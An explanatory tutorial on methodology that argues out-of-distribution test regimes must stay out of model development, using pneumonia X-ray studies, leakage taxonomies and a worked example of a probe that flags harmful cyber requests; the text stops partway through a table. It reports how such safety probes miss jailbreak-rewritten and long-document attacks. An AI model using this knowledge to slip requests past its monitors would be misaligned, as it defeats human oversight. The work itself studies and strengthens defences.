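# Keeping out-of-distribution test data out of feature design, model selection and threshold tuning

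## What an out-of-distribution test is for

An out-of-distribution test measures a machine-learning model's performance on data that differ in kind from its training data. A hospital group might test a pneumonia detector on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. A company that screens requests to a chatbot might test its filter in a language missing from the training set. Developers run such tests because a model in use usually encounters unfamiliar conditions, and good results in familiar conditions are a weak guide to how it will perform in them. The test supports a conclusion about unfamiliar conditions only if developers did not use its data to build the model, a requirement they can easily break without noticing.

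### Training, validation and test data

Supervised learning starts from examples that pair an input, such as an X-ray, with a correct answer, or label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually divide their examples into training, validation and test data. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels of the training data. Developers use the validation data, often called tuning data in medical papers, to make choices that training does not settle, such as how long to train or which of several models to keep. They use the test data only to measure the finished model's performance. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used this division for X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 70% of the patients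 in the training data, 10% in the tuning data and 20% in the test data.

Most developers split their data into training and test parts at random. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, because it fails on new ones, but not a model that relies on a pattern specific to the dataset, because the test part contains the same pattern. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

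The X-ray study found something similar in real data. A model trained on images from two hospital systems, NIH and Mount Sinai, scored 0.931 on fresh images from those two, on a scale (explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH ones, and a network could recognise the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861 on the combined test set. Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to create a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two sites. Scores rose on fresh images from those sites, but not on the Indiana images. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its score of 0.815 is rough (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the resampling experiment is strong evidence that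 the model was relying on differences between the hospitals.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution, in this context, is the set of probabilities with which inputs x and labels y turn up together, written p(x, y). In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a distribution that differs in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, give each kind of change a name and a symbol:

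- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast are different.
- Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, p(y). In the X-ray study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.
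- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two, p(y|x), so that the same input calls for a different answer. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying shifts, describe a case from genetics: a protein may bind to a given DNA sequence in one type of cell and not in another.

Gardner and colleagues add that almost every real shift mixes all three in unknown proportions. Mount Sinai's patients, for instance, were also about sixteen years older on average than the NIH's. A coarser unit, the shift regime, is therefore more useful in practice. A shift regime is one identifiable way that data differ from the training data, such as a new hospital, a new language or longer inputs. Many papers call it a domain.

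"Out-of-distribution" describes where data come from, not how well a model performs on them. Koh and colleagues found no substantial loss of performance on the task they tried with driving images when the weather, time of day and location changed. In the TableShift collection, the loss of accuracy ranges from about 1 percentage point, for predicting incomes in a different region, to 34 points, for predicting pupils' answers at different schools. Koh and colleagues' collection and TableShift both admitted only datasets on which performance dropped, so neither can show how large a typical loss is. In medicine, a review cited in *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the algorithms examined did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them much worse.

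### What the score estimates

Suppose the pneumonia detector is for sale, and some of next year's buyers will be hospitals whose scanners and patients the developers have never seen. The developers cannot collect test data from future customers, but they can hold out the data from one hospital they already have, build the whole system without it, and test on it at the end. Readers take the resulting OOD score as an estimate of performance under conditions the developers did not know when they built the system. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim of such benchmarks as simulating a situation in which the test distribution is unknown.

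The Indiana images can stand in for future buyers' data only if the developers work as though they had never seen the images. If they use the images to adjust the system, the Indiana score may still accurately describe how the system does in Indiana. But next year's buyers won't get a similar adjustment, so the score will usually overestimate how well the system will do for them.

Whether data must be kept out of development therefore depends on the claim being tested. A team that builds a detector for Indiana alone, and says so, may train on some Indiana images and test on others. That is a legitimate in-distribution (ID) test, but the team would be wrong to describe its result as evidence about hospitals in general.

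Even a careful out-of-distribution (OOD) test covers only the kinds of data in it, so a good score on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence about unfamiliar data in general. One of the WILDS datasets has a single test hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn that performance can vary considerably between domains. For question-answering systems, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that the datasets commonly used as OOD tests differ vastly in how well they reveal a model's dependence on superficial cues.

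### A detector of harmful requests

Later sections will use the following example. A company offers a language model to the public and wants to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks before the model answers them. Its engineers collect short English prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) as input. A probe adds little computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. Once deployed, the probe will also receive inputs from three shift regimes: long documents with a harmful request buried inside, requests in other languages, and disguised requests, such as an attack plan presented as fiction.

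Google DeepMind has built a detector much like this for its Gemini models, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained its probes without long documents, partly because including them multiplied the cost of training by 22. It kept long documents and jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards) for the test. The simplest probe, which averages its reading over the whole text, missed 13.69% of short attacks, 70.48% of attacks rewritten with known jailbreaks and 99.13% of attacks placed in long documents.

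A change of language may hurt a probe's performance less than some other shifts do. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes trained in one language transferred strongly to another. Those probes detected whether a model had read instructions planted in outside material, so the result is only suggestive for probes that detect harmful requests.

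Ordinary test data would have given little warning of any of this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe for malicious prompts on 18 datasets. It scored 0.997 on unseen prompts from those datasets, on the same scale as the X-ray models. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it, the pooled score was 0.912.

A probe gives each request a score, and the detector raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. The table shows invented scores for nine requests, four of them harmful. The last column shows the scores when the requests are placed in a long document, assuming that this halves them.

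| Request | Kind | Score as a short prompt | Score in a long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | harmful | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Break into a neighbour's router | harmful | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Explain how a famous data breach happened | harmless | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Get past a shop's login page | harmful | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Check my own code for security holes | harmless | 0.40 | 0.20 |
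| Draft an e-mail that poses as a bank | harmful | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Fix a bug in a sorting function | harmless | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Translate a menu | harmless | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plan a birthday party | harmless | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four harmful short prompts, so its true positive rate (TPR), the share of target cases flagged, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless short prompts, the question about the data breach, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Choosing any threshold involves a tradeoff between the two rates. Raising it to 0.75, for example, would lower the FPR to zero but also lower the TPR to 50%.

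The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random harmless one. Four harmful and five harmless requests make 20 pairs, and the harmful request has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. The X-ray and probe scores quoted earlier are all AUROCs.

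In the long documents the order of the requests is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.85. But no score reaches 0.5, so a detector with its threshold there catches nothing. A report on a detector therefore needs both the AUROC and a figure measured at a particular threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports the AUROC and the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is 1%, a strict setting of the sort that working monitors use. The two measures gave different results when David and Fomin appended to each request a short instruction telling the language model to classify it. On two of their three models, meaningless class names ("A" and "B") improved the AUROC on unseen datasets as much as the real ones ("malicious" and "benign") did. The real names helped further only at the strict threshold, a measurement that David and Fomin call noisy.

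### The rule

A test regime is a shift regime that developers reserve for the final measurement. No data from it may influence any earlier decision, including feature design, model selection and threshold tuning. This influence can be as direct as training on the test labels or as slight as having read how someone assembled the test set.

Features are the properties of an input that a model uses. An analyst lets test data into feature design by picking the twenty columns of a table that correlate best with the label when the test rows are included. This is a form of leakage, which means that information reaches the development of a model but would not be available in the situation the claim is about. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists it among eight types of leakage and reports a survey that found leakage in 294 papers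 across 17 fields. An engineer does much the same after noticing that a metal marker in the corner of a new hospital's X-rays causes a pneumonia detector to make errors, if they crop out the corner and test on that hospital again. Cropping may be a good idea, but the new score no longer measures how the detector performs on a hospital whose data nobody had looked at.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, count the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which developers fix before training), architecture variants and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as part of model selection. The engineers of the request detector would break the rule by trying twenty settings and keeping the one that does best on the long documents reserved for the test, or by ending training when the score on the disguised test requests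 peaks. They can instead choose with a validation regime, which is a shift regime set aside for making choices and different in kind from every test regime. For example, they could tune on other languages and leave long documents and disguised requests alone until the end. Koh and colleagues likewise ask WILDS users to develop with separate OOD validation sets and use the OOD test sets only for final evaluations.

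Tuning a threshold on test data probably attracts the least suspicion, because it doesn't change the model. Hahlbohm and colleagues took a model that had come second in a 2020 competition for detecting blood clots in the lungs and tested it on 1,038 patients in Dresden. They used the cut-off that maximised the TPR minus the FPR on those same patients. A hospital installing the software would have to fix its cut-off without knowing which patients had clots. For detecting whether a patient had any clot, the best cut-off was 0.50, which a user might well have chosen unaided, so the reported TPR of 80% is probably close to fair. For clots in the central arteries it was 0.31, which few would have guessed. In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues similarly set the threshold on each test set, including Indiana's, at the level that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases there. The AUROC figures in both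 papers are unaffected, because they don't depend on a chosen threshold.

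## What counts as using the test regime

The case for keeping test data out of development is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The claim concerns regimes that the developers do not know when they build the system.
2. A choice made on the test regime uses information that the developers will lack for those unknown regimes.
3. A gain made with that information need not appear in other regimes.
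4. The resulting score therefore does not support the claim.

The third premise is an empirical question, which the next section covers. The first two determine which uses of the test regime break the rule, and neither is true of every project.

### Generalisation and adaptation

The first premise depends on what the developers want to claim. *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, first requires researchers to state the population or distribution that their claim is about. Two kinds of claim matter here. A generalisation claim is that a system will work in regimes its developers knew nothing about. An adaptation claim is that a system will work in one particular regime after its developers have used data from that regime.

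Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz sort research problems by the data that developers may use. In domain generalisation, developers have labelled data from several training domains and nothing from the test domain. In domain adaptation, they also have unlabelled inputs from the test domain, and in transfer learning they have labelled examples from it. Researchers can study all three problems with the same images, so readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name which claim a score supports.

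The first premise is doubtful for some popular benchmarks. Several of them test whether a model trained on photographs and other kinds of picture can recognise cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of them. That person needs an adaptation claim. The premise fits the seller of a pneumonia detector much better, because the seller doesn't know who some of next year's buyers will be.

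The second premise is about information. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) counts information as leaked only if it should not legitimately be available, and developers legitimately know some things about regimes they have never seen. For instance, a team that expects scanners to differ in brightness can vary the brightness of its training images without opening any files from the test hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow such prior knowledge for datasets with natural differences between domains, but rule it out for a dataset of artificially rotated digits, where anyone who knows how the test was made knows exactly what to add to the training data.

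A choice does not use the test regime if the team would have made the same choice with a different regime reserved for the test.

### Degrees of access

Developers can use a test regime more or less directly. The table gives examples for the detector of harmful requests, with long documents as the test regime, starting with the most direct.

| Access | What the engineers might do | Claim that survives |
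|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled test examples | Add some of the long documents, with their labels, to the training data | Adaptation, if they test on other long documents |
| Selecting by labelled scores | Train twenty probes and keep the one that does best on long documents | Adaptation, if they test on other long documents |
| Using unlabelled inputs | Rescale the probe's scores by their average on long documents | Adaptation; generalisation too, if the product does its own rescaling in every new regime |
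| Reading the errors | Notice that the probe misses requests in footnotes, and add a feature for footnotes | Adaptation, if they test on other long documents |
| Knowing how someone built the test | Learn that every harmful request is in the middle of its document, and have the probe read only the middle | Neither, because real attackers can put a request anywhere |
| Learning from earlier papers | Choose a type of probe because it did well on the same long documents in a published paper | Generalisation, in a weaker form |

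Less direct access to the test data can do more damage. For example, an engineer who knows that the requests are always in the middle of the test documents may gain more than one who has a thousand unlabeled test documents.

Training on labelled examples from the test domain can raise accuracy substantially. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on 80% of every domain in five datasets, including the test domains, and tested it on the other 20%. Its average accuracy was 86.8%, while the best single method that used no data from the test domain reached 78.1%. The gap was much wider on wildlife camera images, at 92.4% against 58.5%. The higher figures are sound measures of adaptation because the model was tested on images it had not trained on. Teterwak and colleagues treat them only as an upper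 bound for methods that have to generalise.

It is harder to decide whether using unlabelled inputs counts as using the test regime. If the engineers compute the average score on long documents and adjust the probe once, they have adapted it to long documents. If the product instead recomputes the average for whatever inputs it receives after deployment, it will have the same information in every new regime, so the second premise fails and a generalisation claim can still hold. The engineers must still design the recomputing step without the long documents, and the test must not supply more inputs than the product would have in use.

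Reading the errors tends to reveal more than a score does, because engineers can use a list of missed requests to design new probes as well as to choose among those they have already built. They can safely read the errors after recording the final result. From then on, long documents are a validation regime for them, and any improved probe needs a different test.

No team can entirely avoid learning from earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected published results for more than thirty domain generalisation algorithms, and anyone who designs another will know which ideas did well. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a less visible way that test data can influence a model in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. A team may choose its hyperparameters using only the training domains, as the standard procedure requires, but search a range of values that somebody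 narrowed earlier with the help of test data. Yu and colleagues changed one such range themselves because the model's error on the training data would not go down. That was harmless because they relied only on training data.

### Fresh examples from the same regime

Suppose the engineers split their long documents in two, tune the detector on one half and test it on the other. This stops the detector from benefiting from quirks of individual documents, which is enough for an adaptation claim but not for a generalisation claim, because both halves share whatever long documents have in common.

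The invented scores from the first section show the difference. Long documents halved all scores, so a threshold of 0.5 caught nothing. Engineers who tuned on the first half of the long documents might lower the threshold to 0.25. If the second half had the same pattern of scores, testing on it would confirm that the detector now flags 75% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. But the same threshold would flag 40% of harmless requests in a regime that left scores as they were for short prompts, which the engineers could not discover by testing on more long documents.

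Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used this kind of split in a comparison of nine training methods on seven image datasets. In the oracle version, they chose hyperparameters on 20% of the test domain and measured accuracy on the other 80%. They also limited each method to 20 settings and did not let it stop training early. Average accuracy was still 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points higher, depending on the method, than when they chose hyperparameters on data from the training domains. Because no image was used for both choosing and measuring, noise in the images used for choosing cannot explain the gain. It probably came from knowledge of the test domain, which a buyer with a different domain would not have.

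The same mistake occurs in medicine with patients in place of domains. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. Its training and test sets contained different images, but some images in the two sets came from the same patients.

### Where it fits among kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort their eight types of leakage into three groups:

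- **Training and test data are not cleanly separated.** The researchers have no separate test set, prepare both sets together (by filling in missing values from all the rows, for example), select features on both, or leave duplicates in both.
- **The model uses a feature it should not have.** This is a single type. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it.
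- **The test data do not come from the distribution the claim is about.** The test set contains data from before the training data although the claim is about the future, the training and test examples depend on each other, or the sample is biased. A study of autism, for example, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy of leakage has no separate type for tuning on an OOD test set. If the engineers tune and test on the same long documents, the fault belongs in the first group, because the two sets are not cleanly separated. If they tune and test on different long documents, the fault belongs in the third group, because the test measures performance in a regime the team has tuned for, while the claim is about regimes it has not. The closest type is dependence between examples, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as leakage unless the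 claim is about a distribution with the same dependence, as adaptation claims are.

They also distinguish leakage from failure to generalise. A pneumonia detector that does badly on images from Indiana has a weakness, but its evaluation has no leakage if the developers report the Indiana score and never used those images to develop it.

Leakage is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain at Princeton University, included 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update, more than twice as many papers as their original survey. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law. The list gathers reviews that reported errors and does not sample papers at random, so its total cannot be read as a rate. It also does not show how often researchers tune on OOD test sets, because that is not among the errors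 it names.

Leakage can also change a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors only in the four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth.

### Pretrained models

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images or text (pretraining), then train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning). A team that uses cartoons as its test regime may keep them all out of fine-tuning and still be testing on a familiar regime, because the pretraining data included many cartoons.

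Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned each network on some domains of a dataset and tested it on another domain. In one version they updated only the last layer, so the network depended heavily on what it had learned from ImageNet. In the other they updated the whole network, so it could learn more from the new training data. The table gives the accuracy of both versions and the Fréchet Inception Distance between the test images and ImageNet, which is larger when the images differ more.

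| Test images | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects, photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Household objects, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Household objects, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Animals and objects, paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Animals and objects, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Animals and objects, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

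Updating only the last layer worked better on the images most like ImageNet and far worse on those least like it. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaks information about the test domain. The results are good evidence that scores on photographs depend more on ImageNet than on the fine-tuning data. A benchmark for comparing fine-tuning methods should not reward what a model learned from ImageNet.

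Their proposed remedy has weaker support. They recommend networks pretrained on unlabeled images, partly because updating only the last layer no longer worked best with such networks. But with one of these networks, updating only the last layer gave an accuracy of just 7.5% on the household objects. Its features may have been hard for a single layer to use, in which case the low accuracy would be weak evidence about leakage.

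Yu and colleagues also re-ranked ten methods using label-free pretraining. Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. The new ranking agreed better with the ranking for networks without pretraining (a rank correlation of 0.58, against 0.26 for the old ranking). However, third and seventh place in the old ranking were only 1.2 points apart, and the new procedure also used more test domains at once for two of the five datasets, so pretraining may not account for all of the changes.

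Web image collections are much broader than ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP does unusually well on renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and many researchers took this as evidence of generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions in a web collection of about 200 million images. Even on a strict setting, it found about 16 million renditions.

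They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs, and again on 57 million images picked at random from the whole collection. The two models did about equally well on photographs (36.9% and 37.6%). On renditions, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0%, while the other scored 40.7%. So nearly half of the second model's accuracy on renditions depended on the wider mix of images in its training data.

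An earlier paper, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed the web images most similar to the test images from the training data and found that such similarity could not by itself explain CLIP's results. It did not claim to have created a fair OOD test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifier on the reduced collection and found around 11 million renditions still in it. Like splitting the long documents in two, removing near-copies of test images leaves the test regime in the training data.

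Pretraining on varied data also improves generalisation. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP trained on several visual domains did better on a domain left out of training than a version trained only on natural images. Similarly, in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models pretrained on real tables scored higher on shifted data than models pretrained on artificial ones, but both groups lost about the same amount of accuracy when the data shifted. The real tables seem to have improved the models' fit in general. If they had leaked the shifted data in particular, the loss would probably have been smaller.

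Two other studies try to separate familiar from unfamiliar test images, and both have limits. Teterwak and colleagues measured how closely a pretrained model already matched each test image to its correct label, then divided the images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. The best single method scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones. But the poorly matched images are partly just harder, since even the model trained on the test domains fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. Teterwak and colleagues also placed the dividing line where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise, and that choice itself produces some of the difference between the groups.

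*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six new kinds of image distortion, because web collections already contain the blur and compression found in an older test. The best models now match or beat the best human observers on the new distortions, so their success does not come only from familiar test images. The distortions will stay unfamiliar only while they remain rare in pretraining data.

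For language models, it is often impossible to tell what the pretraining data contained. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports checks of whether two families of models had seen the OOD test sets during pretraining. The checks were inconclusive in most cases, though they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. Even a clear negative result would not have ruled out exposure to similar texts.

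The claims a developer can make after pretraining depend on which part of the system they are about. The language model underlying the request detector has probably read a lot of Portuguese, although the probe's labelled examples are all in English. A good score in Portuguese supports the claim that English labels are enough when the underlying model already knows the language. This result is useful because the deployed detector will use the same language model. The score is much weaker evidence about how the detector will handle slang that attackers invent after pretraining.

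### When the deployment site supplies data

Some developers will have data from the place where their system will be used. A hospital that buys the pneumonia detector might provide 200 labelled X-rays before installation. This information is available in the situation the claim is about, so the second premise fails and the developers should use the images. They should test on other patients from the same hospital, preferably later ones, because the detector will diagnose future patients. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers can also run a model on a small scale in production first, which suits a product better than a scientific claim.

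The seller may want to promise more, namely that the detector will work at any hospital that supplies 200 labelled images. The claim is then that the whole procedure, including the tuning, generalises. To test it, the developers can reserve a hospital and settle every step of the procedure without its data. They then tune the detector on 200 of that hospital's labelled images and measure its performance on the remaining patients. A detector tuned on 2,000 images would probably do better than a buyer with 200 could expect. The developers also cannot try several tuning procedures on the reserved hospital and report the best, because they would be choosing the procedure with information they will not have at the next hospital.

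## Why selecting on the test regime inflates the result

A gain made with information from the test regime may not appear in other regimes, which was the third premise of the argument above. Suppose the engineers who built the request detector train twenty probes, score them all on the long documents reserved for the test, and report the best score. Some of the best probe's lead over the others is luck, some is real but limited to long documents, and the rest would appear in any regime. A short calculation gives the likely size of each part.

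### Three parts of a score

Write the measured accuracy of candidate i as

m + aᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here m is the candidates' mean accuracy on the test regime. The shared part, aᵢ, is how far candidate i is above or below the mean in every regime. The regime-specific part, bᵢ, is a further difference that appears only in the test regime. The last part, eᵢ, is sampling noise from testing on a limited number of documents. All three parts average zero across candidates.

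The engineers see only the total, so they can't select on one part alone. The winner will usually be above average on all three parts, and the part that varies most from candidate to candidate will contribute most to its lead. If the probes barely differed in a, for instance, a could not explain much of that lead. When the parts are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's expected lead exactly in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation.

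Let A, B and E be the variances of the shared component, the regime-specific component and the noise, and let V be their sum. The best of k independent candidates scores c√V above the mean on average, where c is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c is 0.56 for two draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the shared component contributes cA/√V of this difference, the regime-specific component cB/√V and the noise cE/√V.

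Suppose the twenty probes have a mean accuracy of 80% on 1,000 long documents, with standard deviations of 3 points for the shared part and 4 points for the regime-specific part. The noise from testing on 1,000 documents has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 points.

| Part | Variance | Share of the total | Winner's expected lead (points) | On fresh long documents | In a new regime |
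|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 9.0 | 34% | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Regime-specific | 16.0 | 60% | 5.79 | 5.79 | 0 |
| Noise | 1.6 | 6% | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26.6 | 100% | 9.63 | 9.05 | 3.26 |

On average, the engineers would report an accuracy of 89.6%. The same probe would score about 89.1% on fresh long documents and 83.3% in a new regime where the mean was also 80%. The 0.6 points lost on fresh long documents are selection optimism, the part of the selected probe's score that is only sampling noise. The other 5.8 points are a regime-specific gain that is real only on long documents.

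A larger test set would barely narrow the gap between the reported score and the score in a new regime. With 100,000 long documents, the noise almost vanishes, but the gap only shrinks from 6.4 points to 6.0. Trying more candidates widens the gap. With a hundred probes instead of twenty, the winner would lead by 12.9 points on the test and 4.4 in a new regime.

Selecting on long documents doesn't necessarily leave the engineers with a worse probe for other regimes. If they had selected on requests in other languages instead, with the same spreads and the same number of test cases, their winner would also have led by about 3.3 points in every regime except the one they selected on. But those regimes would then have included long documents, so the winner would have scored about 83.3% on the test, a fair estimate of its performance under new conditions.

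### What the calculation assumes

The exact split between the parts depends on assuming a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one probe in twenty happens to pick up a quirk in how the long documents were assembled, and gains 15 points from it. That probe will nearly always score highest, and its lead will be almost entirely specific to that regime.

The calculation also assumes that candidates differ by equal amounts in every regime and that all regimes are equally unlike each other. A more general version uses r, the correlation between the candidates' true accuracies in two regimes. If accuracies vary as widely in the second regime as in the first, the winner's expected lead in the second is r times its expected lead on fresh data from the first. In the example r is 9/25, or 0.36, and 0.36 × 9.05 is again 3.26. Long documents and long conversations would probably have a higher r than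 long documents and Portuguese. If accuracies vary only half as widely in the second regime, the expected lead there is half as large. If r is negative, which is possible, the winner on the test will tend to be worse than average in the second regime.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the candidates are independent, because twenty settings of one probe will tend to have similar scores. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of ρ in all three parts, each number in the table's last three columns is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 they all halve, so the winner leads by 4.8 points on the test, 4.5 on fresh long documents and 1.6 in a new regime. The inflation is smaller in points, but two thirds of the reported lead still disappears in a new regime. In practice the noise probably shrinks more than the other parts, because similar models tend to get the same test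 documents wrong.

### Repeated queries

So far the engineers have trained all their probes first and looked at the scores once, but most teams look at a score, change something and test again. Each look is a query to the test set. The inflation that builds up as the results of earlier queries shape later models is called adaptive overfitting.

An artificial example shows why queries that build on each other can do more harm than the same number of separate ones. A developer tests 100 models that answer at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each model scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best scores about 54%. The developer then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, so that each is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and has all 100 models vote on each question. The majority will be right about 60% of the time. With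 1,000 models it will be right about 79% of the time, though its accuracy on new questions would still be about 50%.

Nobody develops a real detector this way, but a team does something similar, more slowly, when it keeps each change that raises the test score and drops each one that lowers it. When the test data are OOD, some of the changes it keeps will have helped only in that regime, and others only by chance. After a hundred small changes that each helped on long documents, the probe will suit long documents, and testing it on new long documents will not reveal the problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* argues that adaptive overfitting is a greater risk with OOD test data because the best settings for those data are likely to differ greatly from the best settings for the training data.

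### Retests of old benchmarks

Several groups have looked for adaptive overfitting and found little. It ought to be easy to find, because researchers have tuned models on the same few public test sets for many years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from about a decade of research. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the original test images for ImageNet, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

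The drop could have come from developers tuning their models to the old test images, from systematic differences between the old and new images, or from an unlucky new sample. Recht and colleagues ruled out an unlucky sample as the main cause, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about 1 percentage point. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the deep-learning era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more published results to build on. The order of the models also hardly changed on either benchmark. The team could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images, and they concluded that their test sets were slightly harder.

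Comparing drops in percentage points somewhat favours the later models, because a model with few errors tends to lose fewer points from the same shift. The probit scale corrects for this by stretching differences near 0% and 100%. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, both of the CIFAR-10 models just mentioned fell by about 0.45. The later model was therefore probably no more robust than the earlier one, but it showed no sign of extra overfitting.

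A second retest used Kaggle, a website where competitors repeatedly submit predictions, see their scores on a public test set, and receive a final ranking based on hidden data. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public and hidden scores across many competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025).

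### The Delft experiment

Retests of existing models give only indirect evidence of how tuning affected them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measures the effect directly in an experiment on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a set of short artificial signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. Fregonara's earlier master's thesis of the same title (2026) covered only CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D.

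For each benchmark, they ran eight model architectures 30 times each. In every run they drew new training data, split the remaining examples at random into equal validation and test sets, and trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. This produced 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in total. From each run they picked the best of the 30 models twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracy of the two picks.

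| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain from selecting on the test set, by architecture | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48.3% |
| MNIST-1D (short signals) | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41.2% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20.0% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 12.9% |
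| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 25.8% |

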